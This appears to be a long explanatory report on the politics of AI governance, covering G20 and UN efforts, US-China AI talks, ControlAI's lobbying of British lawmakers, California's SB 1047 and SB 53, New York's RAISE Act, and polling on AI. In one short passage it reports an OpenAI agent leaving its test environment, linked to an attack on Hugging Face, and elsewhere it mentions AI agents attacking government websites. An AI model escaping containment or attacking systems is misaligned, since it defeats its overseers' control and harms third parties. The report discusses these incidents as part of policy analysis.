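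The largest obstacle to an agreement is the United States. In September, a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies for governing AI, while Canada leaned toward creating them. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the G20 can't compel anyone, but that governments cite its wording when they act at home. Stanciuc (2026) describes Burnham's hope that Britain can act as an honest broker in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

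Burnham also wants an international agreement before Britain passes a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids rules that clash with other countries' rules, but it also lets the most reluctant G20 member delay British law. The American ban on CFC spray cans suggests that a country can act first without preventing a treaty.

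#### The United Nations

The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI spent three months on their first report. They pointed out that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, said that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

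The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, academics and civil society took part, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive global governance system. Secretary-General António Guterres emphasised access for the billions of people AI has so far left out, and participants also discussed human rights and the digital divide (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026)). Such a broad agenda attracts countries that care little about superintelligence, but makes a specific agreement about it harder to reach.

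The panel may be the more useful of the two, because governments that want the same thing will still choose differently if they estimate the risk differently. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies have to be independent enough to satisfy scientists and attentive enough to politics to satisfy governments, or they lose their authority.

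#### The United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the nuclear statement as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

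In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers both in three sentences. The White House announced that the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

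A warning channel between the United States and China could prevent a disaster even if neither country slows its AI development. A Tsinghua University scholar fears that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents the channel would cover. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

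The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Human involvement would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector who examines a drone can't tell whether an officer will study each target or approve a hundred at a time.

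#### China's export controls

Xi told Trump in September that China and the United States could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". But China's own rules concern who may receive its technology more than how powerful that technology becomes. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

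The controls give Chinese officials practice at deciding which models are sensitive and keeping track of them, which an agreement would require. The controls don't make an agreement more likely by themselves, because a country that only wanted to protect its technology from rivals would adopt much the same rules. They also exempt models that anyone can already download, including people who want to misuse them.

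### What middle powers can do

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain and no seat at the US–China talks, but they still have some influence. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, complains that the rest of the world, including Europe, "is not part of the conversation".

One source of governments' leverage over AI developers is access to their countries' markets. In an earlier made-up example, a three-month delay cost a developer worth $900 billion about $10 billion. If a country that provides 0.5% of the developer's profits shut it out, the developer would lose only about $4.5 billion of its value, so it would rather leave than wait. Four such countries acting together could threaten a loss of $18 billion, which is more than the delay would cost. The threat is only credible if the countries' own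 businesses could manage without the model, which is a reason to keep several suppliers.

The chip supply chain gives a few countries much more power than others. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory the chips need. Any of these countries could make sales conditional on a register of chips. But they would risk retaliation from the United States, which Taiwan and South Korea depend on for defence, so all three are unlikely to try this without American consent.

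Countries that host data centres can require inspections of them. A small country could also develop verification equipment that both powers trust more than each other's, or pay for scientists to join a shared testing body. Burnham has offered other governments the AI Security Institute's expertise so that they don't have to build their own institutes. Those governments' testers would still need access to models, and most developers would have little reason to grant it to each country separately, though they might grant it to a group of countries.

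### Whether agreement is feasible

The case against feasibility is strongest if superintelligence would give whoever got it first a permanent advantage. If the gain from racing alone were 300 points instead of 30, inspectors would have to catch about seven cheats in eight in the 2% column, instead of one in five. No inspection system can guarantee that when a rival might need only a better algorithm and a hidden data centre. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Neither president seems convinced of the danger. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. García Herrero concludes that neither country intends to slow down.

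Supporters of agreements reply that a lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. If racing carried a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, the expected loss of 333 points would exceed even a prize of 300. Rivals have also accepted intrusive inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each side watched. But missiles are much easier to count than algorithms, and by then both governments had believed for decades that nuclear war would be a disaster.

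A treaty to stop superintelligence therefore looks unlikely until both governments take the risk more seriously. Narrower agreements are more plausible. The Tsinghua scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic, but recommends technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The two governments could go further by setting up a register of the largest data centres. It would not slow anyone down at first, but if an accident raised both governments' estimates of the risk, they could agree on limits without first spending years working out how to check them.

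## Persuading lawmakers and passing a bill

Most of the stronger government measures need a vote in a legislature, and few lawmakers have time to study AI. In Britain, a member of Parliament typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. The campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

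### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It started in Britain with no contacts in Parliament, and about three of its staff work on persuading lawmakers there. Its method has five steps.

| Step | What happens | Reported result by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold outreach | Staff email lawmakers they have never met, and keep following up | More than 160 meetings |
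| Briefing | Usually two staff explain the risk, in about 45 minutes | About 48.5% of lawmakers who were not already supporters then sign |
| Signature | The lawmaker signs a short public statement | 125 signatories in 16 months |
| Public statement | The lawmaker warns about superintelligence in their own words | 20 statements |
| Parliamentary action | Lawmakers hold debates or propose laws | Two debates in the House of Lords and one proposed amendment |

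These figures come from an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also supplied data and commented on a draft. The two writers disclose all this and call it an obvious potential conflict of interest.

The 48.5% rate covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. Briefings also don't account for all the signatures. If all 160 meetings were with lawmakers who had not yet signed, a 48.5% rate would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 lawmakers must have signed without a briefing.

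Some of the lawmakers who signed probably followed colleagues. In a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because signing early was riskier. After 40 to 50 had signed, supporters began introducing the campaign to other lawmakers. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent over 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Briefings were more effective, producing about one signature for every two held, though the emails may also have made some lawmakers more willing to meet.

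The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a Climate and Nature Bill, is the most similar in structure. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, is the one that most clearly led to a law.

| | ControlAI | Zero Hour | The Big Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 125 lawmakers | 246 MPs and peers | 412 MPs |
| Time taken | 16 months | About 5.5 years | 3.5 years |
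| Supporters per year | 94 | 45 | 118 |
| Staff working on Parliament | About 3 | 1 to 2 | 10 to 20 |
| Supporters per year for each of those staff | 31 | 22 to 45 | 6 to 12 |
| Main method | Private briefings | Pressure from constituents | About 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of over 100 organisations |

*The supporters-per-year figure for the Big Ask and the staff ratios for both climate campaigns are calculated from the evaluation's figures*

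The evaluation concludes that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient it found. The campaign was clearly fast, but Zero Hour seems to have been about as efficient per staff member, with help from many volunteers. The evaluation also measures ControlAI's campaign from December 2024, whereas García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's rate from 94 supporters a year to 75.

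On the other hand, ControlAI had a harder subject. Most politicians already accepted climate change when both of the other campaigns began, while almost no lawmaker anywhere had publicly acknowledged an extinction risk from AI. The Big Ask also asked for less from each MP, who only had to sign an "early day motion", a formal way for MPs to record an opinion. But the Big Ask had far more public support, and the government announced a climate bill within 18 months.

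### From a signature to a law

ControlAI's statement cites experts' warnings about extinction, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise before it won the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting the party. The statement doesn't mention a ban.

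This wording lets people with different aims sign the same text. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, told Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as guardrails and formal recognition of the threat. Another signatory might want less AI development of every kind. Such a coalition can grow quickly but may split when a bill forces its members to choose between those aims.

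In September 2026, over 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Sobel had earlier tried to amend a government cybersecurity bill, with ControlAI's help and the support of MPs from three parties. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes the amendment, which would allow ministers to give themselves the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power, and data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises.

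Ministers could use the power only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a breach or failure of an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. They could not use it against a model that had alarmed its testers but had not yet contributed to such an incident. The power would also do little about a model running in an American data centre.

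On 16 June 2026, the Commons debated the bill and rejected a different amendment by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). That amendment would only have required the government to publish a strategy on its dependence on foreign technology. If MPs cannot win even that against the government's wishes, they are unlikely to win a power to shut down data centres.

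Ministers were not planning a law of their own. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes training a frontier model there illegal. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), a technology lawyer said this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without permission, but a developer that buys licences can train any model it likes.

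Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, then secured another debate for 19 November, the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Such a debate puts a minister's position on record but does not change the law.

After two years, ControlAI had helped to make superintelligence a normal subject in Parliament, but Britain had no law on it. About half of the 93 signatories at Westminster are MPs, roughly 7% of the Commons. The campaign also can't take all the credit for the attention. Breese traces the pressure on the government that autumn partly to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and to AI agents' attacks on government websites. The evaluation acknowledges that some lawmakers might have reached the same views without a briefing.

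### Who ministers meet

ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, the lawmakers who hold no government post. AI companies concentrate on ministers, who decide which bills get time in Parliament. The evaluation used the government's published records of ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. It counted at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, or about 35 a month, compared with roughly one for ControlAI.

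At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, industry accounted for 314 of 350 such meetings. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, more than all organisations outside the industry combined. The real totals are probably higher, because the records leave out informal contact and meetings with ministers' advisers.

These counts measure access, which is only part of influence. A minister might meet Google to discuss a new data centre or hospital software, and governments need to hear from the companies they may regulate. As lgonza and the co-author note, a meeting with an AI company is not in itself evidence of undue influence. The imbalance still matters, because a minister who hears from nine industry representatives for every person outside industry will learn much more about a rule's costs than about the risks it addresses.

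García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, more than one for every two members of Congress, though they also work on tax, trade and other subjects. ControlAI had the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff in the United States. By March 2026, it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, according to Andrea's (2026) post about its results.

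A small group can't match the companies' numbers, but it can tell lawmakers about AI's risks, which lobbyists don't. Several British lawmakers and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing. A government could also reduce the imbalance, for example by inviting an outside safety expert whenever a minister meets developers about a proposed rule.

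### What works in a meeting

García Martínez begins a briefing with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called extinction risk from AI a global priority. The lawmaker can read the list of signatories, which makes people curious about why the developers themselves are worried. Without the list, a campaigner would have to prove alone that AI could cause extinction.

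Lawmakers sometimes reply that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This reasonably answers the charge of hype, although sincere experts can still be wrong.

A lawmaker who signs will have to defend the decision to colleagues and constituents, so the argument has to be easy to repeat. ControlAI uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built" to explain that engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and so can't fully predict it. Another argument is that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first, as the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft do. Sceptics can object that nobody has a calculation for AI equivalent to the one engineers use for the load on a bridge.

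The briefing also needs a specific request. One lawmaker interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, García Martínez has raised possible next steps earlier in the conversation. These steps might include asking a minister a question, speaking in a debate or supporting an amendment.

Early on, staffers and MPs warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers had signed one by February 2026. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should not abandon a central message because a few people dislike it, and advises them to give every party the same message and admit uncertainty. Lawmakers' party affiliation made less difference to the meetings than García Martínez had expected. Their background, such as experience with computer science or environmental problems, mattered more.

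All of this comes from one campaigner's experience. The share of lawmakers who signed rose from about one in three in May 2025 to almost one in two a year later. Better briefings could explain the increase, but so could the growing list of supporters or the news about AI. To separate these causes, someone would have to vary the message at random.

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran an experiment with an AI think tank, emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails contained a story, expert information, or, as a control, only a description of the think tank. Each of these three types came in two versions, one emphasizing technological competition and the other ethics.

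One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for a webinar about AI, or attended it.

| Content of the email | Engagement compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Expert information | 28% higher |
| A story | 34% higher |

Stories and expert information worked about equally well, as did the competitive and ethical framings. The percentages are relative, so the absolute effect may have been small. For example, if 10% of offices had responded to the control email, about 13% would have responded to either of the others.

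Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislatures in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*) see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information need it most. A well-staffed legislature that has not yet passed an AI law looks like a good place for an advocate to start.

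The experiment is a limited guide to 2026. It took place a year before ChatGPT's release, none of its emails warned about extinction, and clicking a link is very different from voting for a law. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that advocates have to choose between human stories and technical evidence, or that they have to present AI safety as a way to beat China.

Randomized experiments can also test whether briefings work. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature, each on four bills chosen at random from 16 real ones. This let him compare the positions of lawmakers who had been briefed on a bill with those of colleagues who had not. ControlAI could run a similar test when it enters a new country. If it had 200 lawmakers on its list, it could brief a random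 100 first, wait six months, and count how many in each group had spoken publicly about superintelligence. It would lose some early supporters by waiting, but donors and other campaigns would learn much more than they can from a total number of signatures.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

American states have gone further than Britain by passing laws on frontier AI. Wealthier and Democratic-leaning states pass the most AI legislation, according to *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). California and New York fit that pattern, but supporters in both states had to give up important parts of their bills.

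State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and have a way to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year.

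Wiener made large concessions that August. Among other changes, he dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to the state, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did many investors and several of California's Democrats in Congress. The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

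Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. The size of the models covered therefore can't be what changed his mind. More likely, he signed it because it requires developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks but doesn't restrict which models they may release.

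Newsom's working group had also made it harder for opponents to call the new bill reckless. The bill drew on the group's report, which recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the best-known critics of the bill's predecessor, SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders and helped write the recommendations.

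Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, but welcomed the law afterwards as a route to agreement with the federal government. Some technology trade groups still opposed it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which, like SB 1047, prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's new law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

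| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

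New York's act kept some provisions that California's law lacks. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul's amendments weakened the bill considerably, but its sponsors probably got more than they would have if California had not acted first. Companies already had to meet similar duties in California, so they could hardly call them unworkable in New York.

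### What the concessions cost

The largest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework permits a risky release, the developer can go ahead without breaking that part of the law. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, whatever its own plan allowed.

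In July 2025, Wiener amended SB 53 to require independent audits, to begin in 2030, but he removed them before the final vote. Their removal also matters because the state now has to rely largely on what developers report and what whistleblowers reveal.

SB 53's smaller fines matter less than they seem to. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Both are far less than the $10 billion cost of a three-month delay in the earlier hypothetical example. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek damages and court orders, which could have been much more expensive.

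Even the stronger bill might have done little about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Its duty of care covered only harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but a developer can't do that in time if it doesn't know anything is wrong. Ahmed reports that OpenAI took a week to realise that its agent had left the test environment.

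SB 1047's critics would also dispute how much protection California gave up. They argued that developers would stop publishing models for anyone to download, because they could be liable for how others used them. University researchers and small companies rely on such models, including for safety research. If the critics were right, some of the concessions that weakened the bill's protections also reduced the harm it would have done.

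García Martínez compares these choices to applying for a building permit, where the applicant should protect the parts that hold the building up and not lose the permit over a windowsill. Independent audits were probably essential to SB 53, since a published safety plan is worth much less if nobody outside the company checks whether it works. The exact size of the fines mattered less.

It can still make sense to ask for the stronger law first. Suppose a strong bill would remove 20% of some risk but has a 25% chance of passing, while a weak bill would remove 5% and has a 90% chance. On its own, the strong bill would remove 5% of the risk on average, and the weak one 4.5%. If lawmakers try the strong bill first and fall back on the weak one, as California did, the average rises to about 8.4%. But if the strong bill fails, the state spends an extra year without a law, and a hard fight over that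 bill could make the weak one less likely to pass.

The companies' change of position is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a stronger bill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so supporting the law committed them to little that was new. Their response to a bill that brought back audits, or the power to stop a release, would be much better evidence.

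## What voters reward and what campaign money buys

Politicians win little credit for preventing a disaster, whether the threat is AI or a hurricane. Hurricanes and floods happen often enough for researchers to measure how voters respond to prevention.

### Relief and preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They adjusted for each county's usual politics and for how well the president's party did nationally each year, to estimate whether the party gained votes in a county after the government spent more there.

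Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. Over all later cycles, after allowing for interest and for wear on things like levees, each dollar prevented about $15 of damage.

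On these figures, a president with $270 million to spend could win about 10,000 votes by spending it on relief, or prevent $4 billion in damage by spending it on preparedness but win no votes. Actual spending fits those incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably achieve less, since agencies tend to start with the most urgent ones. The study also wasn't randomised, and presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported their party. Healy and Malhotra adjust for previous votes but may have missed other differences between counties.

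They tested several explanations for what voters did. Simple short-sightedness doesn't fit, because spending just before an election had about the same effect as spending over the previous three years. Finishing a preparedness project within one presidential term, so that a successor couldn't take the credit, didn't help either. The effect depended on who got the money. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it went to local governments for work like clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would reward that.

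Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, is a possible exception. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses to prepare for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share held up 1.9% better in their counties than elsewhere. The government didn't choose the communities at random, so this is weak evidence, but voters may reward prevention they can see and take part in.

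AI safety research has little appeal to voters, because it pays them nothing directly and its successes are invisible. A government could make some of the work more visible, for example by giving named hospitals grants to repair software that AI could help criminals break into. But the most visible measures aren't always the best ones. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security may have received too much attention after the September 11 attacks, partly because passengers see it every time they fly.

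### Impatience or doubt

People might undervalue a distant benefit because they are impatient, or because they doubt it will ever arrive. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested this with a survey about a reform of Social Security, the American public pension programme, that would impose costs immediately. Some respondents read that the reform would avert a crisis five years away, and others read that the crisis was 40 years away. Support was nearly 20% higher for the five-year version, according to their account for Good Authority. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) attributes much of the difference to doubt that the benefit would arrive.

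A government can do little about voters' impatience, but it can make its promises easier to believe. Suppose, for illustration, that politicians have a 10% chance of cancelling a programme in each four-year term. A benefit five years away then has an 88% chance of arriving, and one 40 years away has a 35% chance, so even a perfectly patient voter would value the later benefit less than half as much. If stronger legal protection cut the chance of cancellation to 2% per term, the later benefit would have an 82% chance of arriving.

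*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) argues that support for public investment depends on the institutions that are supposed to deliver it. Voters may fear that officials will use the money for something else, or that a later government will break the promise. An AI safety fund might therefore be more popular if an independent board controlled the money and reported each year on what the fund had achieved.

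Voters may also be less short-sighted than politicians assume. In *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, Christensen and Rapeli (2021) asked people to choose between policies that differed in several ways at once, and found only a slight preference for earlier rewards. But this experiment and those of Jacobs and Matthews measured stated support, whereas Healy and Malhotra measured votes. People can sincerely support a long-term policy, such as building a flood barrier, but still vote based on more immediate concerns, such as the price of petrol.

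An AI measure therefore needs to be both believable and noticeable. Advocates can also describe nearer benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks within the next two years, without exaggerating. Promising a glorious long-run future may not win much support. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans found that they did not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

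### What Americans tell pollsters

Roser (2026) compared five high-quality surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in all of them. The size of the gap depended on the wording, because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

Two large polls in late September 2026 asked about the pace of AI development and safety rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the first, by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The second, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

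Groups that want stricter rules also publish polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) mainly covers regulation, while Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) includes questions about jobs and young people.

| Source | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27% and 8% |
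| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide, published 30 September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Roser, citing Pew | American adults, reported in November 2026 | "More concerned than excited", "more excited than concerned", or in between? | 52%, 9% and 37% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should states be able to regulate AI? | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely, 16% not at all |
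| Tech Oversight | 1,800 registered voters, 17–19 December 2025 | Will AI "eliminate or reduce job opportunities"? | 69% agree, 19% disagree |

The answers depend partly on which drawbacks are mentioned in the question. Quinnipiac told people that safety standards might slow AI down, but a respondent who thought of a delayed cancer drug might have answered differently. The AI Policy Institute tried to address this by pairing most options with the strongest objection to them. Its respondents preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. However, they were volunteers from online panels, who may differ from other voters in ways that weighting can't correct.

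Other polls also suggest that more people want AI to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% of adults wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar preference. But *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These views are compatible, since someone can oppose superintelligence and still want better medical software. A bill that required developers to prove safety before a release would probably be easier to defend than one that halted most frontier training.

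Voters are also more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% called misuse the greater concern, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A candidate could satisfy many worried voters by promising to punish scammers, without doing anything to prevent loss of control over AI.

### What changes votes

Voters who agree with a pollster about AI may still not vote on it, since that could mean giving up a candidate they prefer on taxes or abortion. In an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres when asked an open-ended question about the most important issue for their vote. The economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports both results and concludes that AI was a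 real electoral issue, though not a leading one.

People can also misjudge what they would do. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 Americans, mostly in Republican states, respondents said they would be willing to vote against candidates over AI. In an actual election, they would have to weigh everything else the candidate stands for.

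Even so, a small group can matter in a close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote for a House seat, and AI is the top issue for 0.5% of them, or 1,500 people. If a fifth of them switch from one candidate to the other because of it, the margin changes by 600 votes, since each switch moves it by two. That is 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide only an extremely close race. If 3% of voters cared that much, the same rate of switching would move the margin by 1.2 points.

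The number of such voters may be growing. At the start of 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues, but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Campaigns evidently thought the issue could help them. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime, and one advert in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mainly because it added to existing worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills.

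Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. A party that passed a popular AI law might therefore gain support. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Restricting these companies may win more support than paying for preparedness, because most of the cost would fall on people voters distrust.

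### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

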